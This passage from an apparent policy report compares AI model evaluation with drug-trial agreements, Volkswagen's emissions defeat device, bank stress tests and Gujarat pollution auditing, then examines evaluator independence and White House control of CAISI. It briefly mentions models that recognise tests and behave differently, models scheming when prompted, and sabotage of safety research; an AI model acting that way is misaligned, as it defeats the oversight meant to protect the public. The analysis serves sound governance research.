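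The study shows that some form of shared design is common in these industries, which differ mainly in who collects and judges the evidence. Even in the four regimes with the least public involvement, the regulator helps to develop the standards, though it leaves others to collect and judge the evidence. In nuclear cybersecurity, where the regulator does the most, the audited companies also help to develop the audit, but public bodies judge the evidence. AI is unusual in that the developer so often designs the test alone.

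### Agreeing on a drug trial in advance

In the United States, a drug company can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to agree to the design and size of a trial before it starts, through a formal procedure called a special protocol assessment. According to the FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment Guidance for Industry* (2018), the assessment is meant to determine whether the trial would meet scientific and regulatory requirements.

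If the FDA agrees with a company's trial design, it says so in writing. If not, it sends a "No Agreement" letter that specifies its objections. The company can then run the trial anyway, answer the objections in writing or ask for a meeting, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Special Protocol Assessments*. The company can therefore still choose its own design, but it knows in advance that the agency may not accept the result.

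The agreement binds both sides once the trial begins, though they can change it together in writing. Otherwise, the FDA can abandon it only if the director of the reviewing division identifies a substantial scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. A new reviewer cannot reject the agreed trial just because they would have preferred a larger one. After seeing the data, the company cannot switch to a measure that makes its drug look better.

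But the agreement does not guarantee approval, because the drug may fail the trial or turn out to have dangerous side effects. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* points out that the FDA can even withdraw from the agreement after a company has run the trial as planned and met its goals, for example because doctors' understanding of the disease has changed.

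This happened to Amarin, the maker of a purified fish-oil drug called Vascepa. The FDA had already approved Vascepa for people with extremely high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin wanted to sell it to the much larger group of people who had moderately high levels despite taking statins. Under a special protocol assessment, its ANCHOR trial gave Vascepa or a placebo to about 700 such patients for 12 weeks and measured their triglycerides, which the drug lowered.

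Triglycerides were a surrogate, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, here heart attacks and strokes. While Amarin was working on ANCHOR, large trials of other drugs cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides in people on statins prevented heart attacks or strokes. In October 2013 an expert panel voted against the wider use. The FDA then withdrew the agreement because it no longer accepted triglycerides as a surrogate for cardiovascular risk, according to Citeline's *FDA Makes It Formal, Rescinds SPA For Amarin’s ANCHOR Study*. Fierce Biotech's *Amarin suffers another blow at the hands of the FDA* reports that Amarin's shares fell 15% that morning.

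Amarin asked the FDA to reconsider, but the agency refused. BioSpace's *Amarin Corporation PLC Takes Another Fall As FDA Won’t Reinstate SPA* reports that the FDA said the company's evidence supported testing whether the drug prevented cardiovascular events. The benefit was therefore still unproven, and the FDA later rejected the wider use as well.

Amarin was already running REDUCE-IT, a trial that could settle the question. It followed more than 8,000 patients for about five years, and the 2018 results showed 25% fewer major cardiovascular events among those taking Vascepa. Critics suspect that the mineral oil in the placebo exaggerated the benefit, but in 2019 the FDA approved the drug for reducing cardiovascular risk. The agency's earlier doubts about the surrogate were reasonable, even though the drug probably works.

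CenterWatch reports that the FDA has rescinded fewer than 1% of the more than 1,000 agreements it has made since 1997. Companies still ask for these agreements, so the possibility of withdrawal has not made them worthless.

An AI developer and a public body could make a similar agreement. They might agree on 50 cyberattack tasks, ten attempts at each, a computing budget and a threshold, and promise not to change them after seeing the score. UK AISI already registers its own tests in advance, but a joint agreement would bind both sides and specify who could break it and on what grounds. The exception for scientific issues would be essential, because evaluators might discover halfway through that the model had found the answers online. They would probably need this exception far more often than the FDA does, since AI changes much faster than medicine.

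A drug company must show that its drug works, and a weak trial may miss the benefit, so the company already has a strong reason to look hard for one. A weak test for dangerous abilities tends to help an AI company, because it may miss the danger. An AI agreement would therefore need stricter minimums for elicitation than a drug company needs for its own effectiveness trial.

AI also has no equivalent of REDUCE-IT. The FDA could eventually compare triglycerides with heart attacks, which can be counted. Nobody can wait for a series of biological attacks to learn whether a benchmark score predicted them, so a bad surrogate in an AI evaluation could stay in use for much longer.

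### Volkswagen and the public emissions test

The US government tests a car's emissions on rollers in a laboratory, where a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The schedule is public, so that every manufacturer faces the same test. Volkswagen used this knowledge to write software that recognised the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road.

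In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments on three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had commissioned the work. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, was 0.07 grams per mile. Both Volkswagens in the study met it in the laboratory. On the road, the results were very different:

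| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit |

The Jetta was therefore emitting between about 1 and 2.5 grams per mile. The BMW result shows that a diesel car could meet the limit on real roads, so the Volkswagens had not failed merely because the road was a harsher test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused Volkswagen of cheating, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

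The public body that designed this test had a precise limit and the legal power to keep cars off the market. This helped little while the company knew exactly what the test would look like. Making the test secret would have been one remedy. In 2017 the EU instead began requiring new models to pass an additional test on real roads, where traffic and weather make every trip a little different. It initially allowed them to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

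Regulators of AI could likewise add checks of ordinary use to their formal tests. Hsu and Arnesen did this on a small scale when they compared how models responded to warnings in a test and in real work. But an AI regulator would have a harder job than the West Virginia researchers, even with full access to a company's records, because a model that recognises tests may contain no written rule like the one investigators could look for in Volkswagen's software.

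The larger difference between emissions tests and AI evaluations is that nitrogen oxides can be measured in grams both in the laboratory and on the road. This let the researchers express Volkswagen's deception as a ratio. Nobody can calculate a similar ratio for an AI model, because its score on a simulated cyberattack and the harm it does in use have no common unit.

Dangerous behaviour may also be far too rare for a short check to find. A diesel car emits nitrogen oxides whenever the engine runs, so an hour's drive produces plenty of data. But if a model gives dangerous help in one conversation in a million, a regulator would have to examine about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

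### Bank stress tests and the cost of disclosure

Volkswagen cheated on a test whose procedure was fully public. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has spent years deciding how much of its bank stress test to disclose. The US first used such tests in 2009 to restore confidence in its banks during the financial crisis, according to *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). Michael Barr was at the Treasury then and is now a Fed governor.

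In its bank stress test, the Fed invents a severe recession and uses its own models to project how much each large bank would lose. The projected loss helps determine the bank's stress capital buffer, which is capital it must hold above the ordinary minimum. The Fed therefore controls the scenario, the scoring and the consequences for the bank. Few public bodies have as much authority over the design of any AI test.

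Banks objected that they could not check the models that determined how much capital they had to hold. In December 2024, the month the Federal Reserve announced it would revise its stress tests, the banks' trade groups sued for more transparency and a say in the rules. In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Fed proposed to open both its models and its scenarios to public comment.

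The case for disclosure is that outsiders can find mistakes in a model only if they can see it, and that a bank that understands the test can plan its capital more sensibly. Disclosure is also fairer, because a company can't easily challenge a secret formula that costs it billions of dollars.

Barr voted against the proposal. *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) gives ten objections, several of which concern gaming. Banks could buy more of the assets whose risks the Fed's models underestimate, make their accounts look safer for the test, or take out temporary loss protection that they could not keep up in a real crisis.

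A small invented example shows how the first of these would work. Suppose the Fed's model predicts that one kind of loan will lose 8% in a recession and another kind 4%, but a bank knows that both would really lose 8%. If the bank moves $10 billion from the first kind to the second, its projected loss falls by

$10 billion × (0.08 − 0.04) = $0.4 billion

or $400 million, while its true risk does not change at all. If many banks discover the same error, they will all buy the same loans, and a single mistake in the model could then threaten the whole system. Barr also warned of a "model monoculture", in which banks neglect their own ways of assessing risk and manage to the Fed's test instead.

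Barr expected public comment to push the test toward lower loss estimates, since banks will complain about any model that overstates their losses but have no reason to mention one that understates them. According to Barr, three of the models in the proposal would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion if the Fed had used them in 2024 or 2025. The Fed expected a change to a fourth model to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the fourth model relied on the banking industry's own estimates of income and expenses.

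Consultation also takes time. In February 2026 the Fed kept banks' existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could base the new ones on models that reflected public comments. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* because this froze the buffers at outdated levels, and he cited it as an example of the stagnation he had predicted.

The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will now seek comment every year on the scenarios and on significant changes to the models. From 2028 it will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two annual results. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Barr again cast the only vote against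 the reforms. The trade groups dropped their lawsuit on 3 December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

The arithmetic of averaging explains a reduction of about that size. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are a bank's results in three successive years, the change in its two-year average is

(x₂ + x₃)/2 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 = (x₃ − x₁)/2

so only half of the difference between the first and third results reaches the buffer. If the results vary randomly around a steady level, the typical yearly change is half of what it was. But if a bank suddenly becomes riskier, only half of the increase shows up in the first year. Averaging would be a poor choice for dangerous abilities in AI, which tend to rise from one model to the next, because it would consistently make the newest model look less capable than it is.

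AI testers face the Fed's dilemma too, but they may be able to resolve it more easily. Banks can game the test by learning how the Fed scores their assets, yet they need to know something about the scoring to plan their capital. An AI developer benefits most from knowing the questions, but it does not need them to prepare safeguards. A public body could therefore publish the danger it is testing for, the number of attempts and the threshold, but keep the tasks secret. It could also replace a leaked task, whereas Barr notes that the Fed cannot take back a published model without materially changing it.

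Barr's worry about one-sided comments applies equally to AI. The companies that commented on the White House's draft framework had the expertise and the motive to find every rule that was too strict. A public body that invites comments from developers would need someone else, such as academics or its own red team, to look for rules that are too lenient.

Bank regulators can also measure losses in dollars, and a recession gives them some evidence of whether their projections were too high or too low. This check is imperfect because severe recessions are rare and never match the Fed's scenario exactly. But AI evaluators lack even an agreed unit for comparing predicted and actual harm.

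### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on a related question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report the readings to the regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, the same conflict of interest that critics see when AI developers control their own tests.

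The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to try a different system for two years, and published the results in 2013. Their sample was 473 factories. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

- factories no longer chose their auditors, who instead received their assignments at random
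- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund
- independent technical staff repeated a random selection of the auditors' readings, a procedure called back-checking
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every factory the auditors reported really was over the limit, the share of "clean" factories that were in fact over it was

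(0.59 − 0.07) ÷ (1 − 0.07) ≈ 0.56

or about 56%. A regulator who knew nothing about a factory would have put its chance of breaking the limit at 59%, so a clean report was almost worthless. This is a real example of a biased all-clear, and a more extreme one than the invented developer who clears half of all dangerous models.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the honesty or skill of particular auditors. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the usual spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate readings.

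Because factories entered the new system at random, the difference in pollution is good evidence that the system caused it. Stein and colleagues' comparison of nine industries can't provide this kind of evidence about cause. But the experiment tested the main changes together, so it can't show how much randomly assigning auditors would have achieved without central payment or back-checks. A government that copied only one of these changes might get much less of the benefit.

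The result supports proposals to assign evaluators to AI developers, but it is little evidence about who should design a test. Auditors in both groups measured the same pollutants against the same limits, which the factories, like AI developers in this comparison, had no power to change. The experiment varied only who chose, paid and checked the auditors. Independent auditors could honestly carry out a badly designed AI evaluation and still report that a dangerous model was safe.

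Back-checks would also be less conclusive for AI. If two technicians measure the same chimney under similar conditions and get very different readings, at least one of them has probably made a mistake or lied. But two honest teams can get very different scores from the same model because one tried harder to elicit its abilities. A back-check could confirm that an evaluator had followed an agreed protocol, but someone would have to decide how many attempts, how much computing power and which tools the protocol should require.

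Gujarat's factories cut pollution because their regulator could punish them, including by closing them. UK AISI and its American counterpart could get more truthful reports by adopting every part of the new system, but only a regulator such as the European Commission could make a developer act on those reports.

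## Independence from developers, funders and politicians

In Gujarat, auditors reported pollution more truthfully once factories could no longer choose and pay them. AI developers still choose their outside evaluators. In September 2026 the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have no uniform rules and much less power than the companies they assess.

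An evaluator is independent if it can choose its methods, interpret its results and publish them without pressure from anyone with a stake in the outcome. Pressure includes any reward or penalty that might depend on the findings, such as a fee, a job offer, dismissal or loss of access to a model. An evaluator can be free to reach its own conclusions but not to publish them, or independent of developers but not of politicians. Anyone who calls an evaluator independent therefore needs to say whom it is independent of, at which step of its work, and what evidence shows this.

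### Developers, rivals, donors and governments

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes AEF-1 as the first set of standards for evaluating the most advanced AI. AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test models. Its first version was last updated on 4 December 2025, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first evaluators to adopt it.

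AEF-1 mainly protects evaluators from the developer whose model they are testing. It requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", as quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critique of the standard. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, and their payment cannot depend on the results.

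Bak-Coleman objects that the rule on control does not cover the developer's competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator testing Anthropic's models, and would gain if the results were alarming. AEF-1 would require the evaluator to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it, but would not forbid the arrangement. Two American heart associations are stricter when they write medical guidelines. They let an expert with ties to a competing drug's maker join the discussion, but not vote on the affected recommendations.

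In November 2026 OpenAI announced that the company Goodfire would assess it from the inside. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, which could create a conflict of interest. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire.

Donors can also have an interest in an evaluation's results. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This removes the most obvious conflict, but Bak-Coleman points out that under AEF-1 an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Donors who own shares in a developer might prefer reassuring results, while those who give because they fear AI might prefer alarming ones. Such preferences don't show that a donor has influenced a result, but readers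 would want to know about them.

Evaluators that do charge fees have trouble spreading them across enough clients. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit firm should not depend heavily on any one client, and note that other fields often cap each client's share of a firm's annual fees at 10% or 15%. An evaluator that worked equally for all six companies in the September pact, and for nobody else, would get about 17% of its fees from each, which is above both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of work.

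The standards cover independence from politicians less fully. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from "commercial or political influence" and count government bodies among the possible auditors, but the safeguards they propose mostly concern money and jobs. These would do little to protect a testing body from a minister who can cut its budget or replace its director.

### Choosing the method, reaching a conclusion and publishing it

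A company can invite an outsider to check its tests without giving up control over their design. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists confirming a developer's evaluations and adding "methodological independence" as separate benefits of outside assessment. An outsider who only confirms that a model solved 10% of tasks on one attempt has checked the result but accepted the company's decision to allow only one attempt. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of validating those the company has selected.

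SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters, and says publicly if its access was inadequate. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove results just because they are unfavourable. SecureBio also states whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

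METR's investigation of Anthropic shows why an evaluator's freedom to publish should be assessed separately from its freedom to reach conclusions. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", and METR's criticism of the company's risk report supports his claim. But Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence that METR was much less independent in what it could publish.

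In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want developers to redact reports only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's commercial and safety reasons for redacting METR's report might well fit that list. The time limit would probably matter more in such a case, because the company would eventually have to release the evidence. The signatories also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to a company's board, which could then learn of a finding withheld from the public.

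### What readers can check

Outsiders can't observe pressure directly, so they have to rely on what evaluators disclose. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard summary to accompany every evaluation. It would cover six things:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they tested and why
- how they tested it
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
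- how they were selected and paid, which Staufer and colleagues call integrity
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can seek corrections

Staufer and colleagues scored how thoroughly 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 covered each item, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information). The reports averaged 1.25 for what they tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Only three reports scored above zero for integrity, and in all three a developer (Google or Cohere) was describing its own models. Every report by METR, Apollo Research or UK AISI scored zero for integrity.

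Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so a zero for integrity does not mean that the evaluator had a conflict of interest or did bad work. But readers of an outside evaluation have the greatest need for the missing information, because they can't assume that the evaluator and the developer have the same interests. The reports also came out before the AEF-1 standard, and METR now publishes a checklist based on it.

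A checklist can still miss important ties. Bak-Coleman quotes a question in AEF-1 about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company but did not work there yet, so METR could accurately answer "No". Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures as evidence of the job talks, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the question required. In another case, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention his former job.

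Medical and scientific journals ask authors about past competing interests as well as current ones. *PNAS* counts those from the 48 months before an author submits a paper, while the EU's rules for expert evaluators cover contracts from at least the previous 12 months. AEF-1 could adopt a similar period and add a question about job offers. These easy changes would deal with two of Bak-Coleman's most persuasive examples. Government testers could answer the same questions, even though nobody pays them per evaluation.

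Evaluators also need to disclose an evaluation's purpose. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks them to specify why they developed a test and which contexts its results apply to. This would help readers notice if a funder had wanted a narrower question answered than the one in the headline.

### Independence is not competence or impartiality

Independence concerns only the pressures on an evaluator, so it does not guarantee competence, the skill to run a good test, or impartiality, the fair judgment of evidence. A professor with no ties to any developer might know too little about elicitation to find a dangerous ability. Another might understand the models very well but have decided in advance that they are all dangerous. The European Commission treats an evaluator's qualifications and independence as separate requirements.

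An evaluator under pressure can still be fair. METR, for example, criticised Anthropic's risk report even though it relied on the company for data. But readers cannot count on every evaluator to be fair, and they usually cannot check whether one has been. Independence is valuable because it helps evaluators stay fair and gives people who cannot see the evidence more reason to believe that they are.

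Strict independence rules can make audit teams less competent, since many of the best evaluators have worked for AI companies or own shares in them. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose that the lead auditor may not own shares in the audited company and that other team members must disclose theirs. They also recommend a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, someone who had recently left a developer could do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it.

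This compromise works only if the lead auditor understands enough to question the specialist. Otherwise, the former employee could effectively decide the result while someone else signs the report. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger but point out that a lead auditor could lead in name only under any rules. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

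### Evaluators who want to be invited back

A private evaluator usually needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model. Adan and colleagues note that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. METR refuses payment but accepts access and tokens from the companies it works with. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would affect all three.

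Access can reward a favourable finding even if payment does not. Suppose that after each evaluation a developer invites the evaluator back with probability 0.9. The expected number of further evaluations is

0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9

Now suppose that a critical report reduces the chance of the next invitation to 0.6, after which the chance returns to 0.9. The expected number becomes

0.6 × (1 + 9) = 6

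In a hypothetical case, an evaluator loses a third of its expected future work because of a result, even though its fee never depended on that result. Expecting to lose the invitation is enough to put pressure on the evaluator, even if the developer threatens no one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that banning results-based payment does not solve this problem, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot solve it either.

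Developers also have a reason to invite critics back, since praise from an evaluator that never criticises anyone has little credibility. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, and Anthropic gave METR deeper access in August. But one case does not show how developers usually respond, and Anthropic had more reason than most to want a credible evaluator because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

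The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want companies to promise not to retaliate against evaluators, including through lawsuits, and want evaluators to have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They also want each company to give several evaluation organisations access, so that it can't easily rely on the friendliest one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on a single company's money. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would bring together the fund's first members. The evaluators would be independent of the industry as a whole only if someone else chose them.

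A fund would not give auditors access either. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This would discourage refusal, but a company that had never agreed to an audit could ignore their conclusions. A legal right of access, like the Commission's, is more dependable.

### Public testers and the companies they need

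UK AISI and CAISI do not need developers' fees or private donations. But their agreements with developers are voluntary, so they have much the same reason as METR to avoid offending a company. A government has more ways to respond than METR does, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed, but the testers don't control those powers.

Public testers also recruit from the companies they test. UK AISI has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a former Anthropic researcher briefly directed CAISI in April 2026. These recruits know how developers elicit a model's abilities and where a company's tests are likely to be weak. They may also have friends at their old employer, own shares in it, or hope to return to the industry at a much higher salary. The waiting periods and disclosures that Brundage and colleagues recommend would suit government testers as well as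 private ones, although long waiting periods might leave government testers with very few qualified applicants.

Ministers can change what a public tester works on. In February 2025, the Labour government elected the previous July renamed UK AISI and announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. UK AISI had previously listed societal impacts among its testing priorities, but its examples were the manipulation of people's beliefs and whether AI gives safe advice, not bias, so it is unclear how much testing the announcement stopped.

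Elected ministers are entitled to set a public body's priorities, and redirecting future tests is much less serious than changing the result of a finished one. But a government can avoid an embarrassing finding just as effectively by making sure nobody looks for it. The British change narrowed UK AISI's freedom to decide what to test. It does not seem to have stopped the institute from publishing unwelcome results, since it has disclosed its own failure to contain a test.

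The new name alone is weak evidence of anything. The American body and the international network of testing institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names, while UK AISI still lists Canada's and Singapore's institutes under names that include the word.

### CAISSI and the White House

Political control has gone much further in the United States. CAISI's director lost the job in April 2026, within days of starting. The Associated Press reports that he was fired, while *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story from June carried by Hindustan Times, reports that the White House asked him to resign. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, and some officials thought he lost the job because of the administration's feud with the company. His replacement resigned after a few months. In November the centre, by then called CAISSI, still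 had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

A waiting period like the one Brundage and colleagues propose might also have kept a recent Anthropic employee from leading CAISI. But such a rule would apply to everyone and take effect before the appointment. Removing a director after a few days, without a published rule, may reduce one company's influence, but it also shows the next director that the job depends on the White House's approval.

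In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. The White House also told the centre to remove its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies. The Journal's sources saw the halt in publishing as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluations. Some other officials were upset because they thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

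The White House announced on 3 August that the order's testing framework was finished, but CAISSI had not resumed publishing reports by November. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

Halting publication gave other organisations more control over what the public learned. Anthropic reported CAISI's verdict on Fable 5's new safeguards, and UK AISI reported CAISI's joint conclusion on Kimi K3. A testing body that cannot publish must rely on a partner to report its findings accurately, even when that partner is the company it tested.

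The administration planned in October to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI.

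In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same change that The Information described. An informal arrangement is particularly hard for outsiders to assess because no public document has to specify what the White House may ask for, see first or change.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also worries that treating model safety as a matter of national security favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others expect the change to benefit the centre, because officials who work close to the president may find it easier to get their warnings heard and perhaps to secure more funding.

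CAISSI would benefit from more money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. A poorly funded tester is more likely to need computing power from the companies it tests, and Anthropic has already promised to provide some for government evaluations. A larger budget could make CAISSI less dependent on developers but more dependent on the White House. As of November, however, the Associated Press had reported only hopes of more funding.

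Industry influence is also more complicated than critics suggest. OpenAI has asked for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's technical ability and its relationships with leading companies. OpenAI may want a competent tester, or it may prefer a tester it knows to the security agencies, which could delay its releases. Those agencies might push for harsher findings than industry would like, while David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that excessive testing could slow innovation. Political pressure could therefore make a result too reassuring or too alarming, depending on who applies it.

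### Which pressures are documented

Government evaluators do not depend on fees or donors, but they are exposed to pressure from politicians, and they still depend on developers for access unless a law guarantees it. The available evidence is much better on who has power over evaluators than on whether anyone has used that power to change a finding.

| Source of pressure | Documented | Feared |
|---|---|---|
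| Developers' control of access | Developers choose who tests unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted METR's evidence | Evaluators soften their findings so that they will be invited back |
| Jobs in the industry | An evaluator discussed a job with Anthropic while assessing it | Evaluators favour a past or future employer |
| Donors | METR relies on donations | Donors with a stake in AI influence results |
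| Politicians | British ministers changed UK AISI's remit, and American officials halted CAISI's publications | Officials alter findings before anyone outside government sees them |

The Associated Press describes no case in which an official altered a CAISSI finding. That is weak reassurance while the centre publishes nothing, because outsiders cannot compare its original findings with what officials later say.

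## Where policy relevance and independence conflict

The White House plans to bring senior CAISSI staff into its own offices. This could make the centre's tests more useful, because staff would learn what decision-makers need to know. It could also make the findings less trustworthy, because decision-makers would have more chances to influence what the centre reports.

### What makes a result usable

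Policy relevance is the degree to which a result answers a question that a public decision depends on, in time for that decision. To illustrate its value, suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, and delaying any model would do 20. Without a test, they would allow the release, because its expected harm is 0.10 × 100 = 10, which is less than the harm from delay.

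Now suppose they have a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It flags a model with probability 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135. If officials delay every flagged model, their expected cost is

(0.10 × 0.10 × 100) + (0.135 × 20) = 3.7

so the test has saved them 6.3 units. It would have saved nothing if every possible result had led to the same decision.

A test can fail because it measures the wrong thing. A government deciding whether to delay a model's release needs different evidence from a hospital deciding whether to use the model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns against confusing the company under evaluation with the people whose decisions the evidence should support.

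Officials also need to decide in advance which result would lead to which action. Otherwise, Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, people tend to read the same result in opposite ways. If a model schemes when a tester prompts it to, worried readers focus on the scheming and sceptics on the prompt. An agreed threshold stops both sides from choosing their standard after seeing the score, though it doesn't make either side right.

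Timing matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after release. Officials also need to know how uncertain a result is. If the plausible range includes the threshold, another two weeks of testing may be worth the delay.

### How public benchmarks matched the EU's risks in 2025

In *Bench-2-CoP* (August 2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues measured how well familiar benchmarks covered the risks named in the EU's Code of Practice. They chose five benchmarks that leading developers often cited in their public reports and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, sorted all 194,955 questions in the six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that the Code tells companies to consider.

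On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. (A question could count towards both.) Not one question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research on its own. Prandi and colleagues also worked out which abilities and tendencies contribute to each of the Code's four main risks:

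| Risk | Questions on any contributing factor | Share of all questions | Questions on the most direct abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 |

The figure for manipulation looks reassuring only because it includes questions about invented facts and social bias. Questions about persuading or deceiving people made up 0.3% of the total. For loss of control, 813 of the 844 questions concerned a model's values. Most of those came from philosophy exams, and a model can know a lot about ethical theory and still disobey its operators.

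The choice of benchmarks explains part of the gap. Most of the six test general knowledge or reasoning, so one would expect few questions about weapons. Prandi and colleagues left out a SecureBio test, although their survey showed that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. They also acknowledge that companies commission private evaluations. The smallest counts are also uncertain. Gemini agreed closely with experts on a sample of 597 questions, but a sample of that size would probably contain no weapons questions, so the agreement is little evidence of how well the model found them.

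The study therefore doesn't show that companies ignored these dangers. OpenAI had published biology results for ChatGPT Agent a month earlier. But a regulator who relied on the best-known public scores would have learned almost nothing about three of the four risks.

Regulators can now find much better tests for the risks the EU has identified, but the public often can't check the results. DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry with dangerous uses, UK AISI has tested whether models sabotage safety research, and Anthropic and METR have tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. DualChem's questions are secret, as is most of the evidence on Anthropic's research.

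### Why relevance can cost independence

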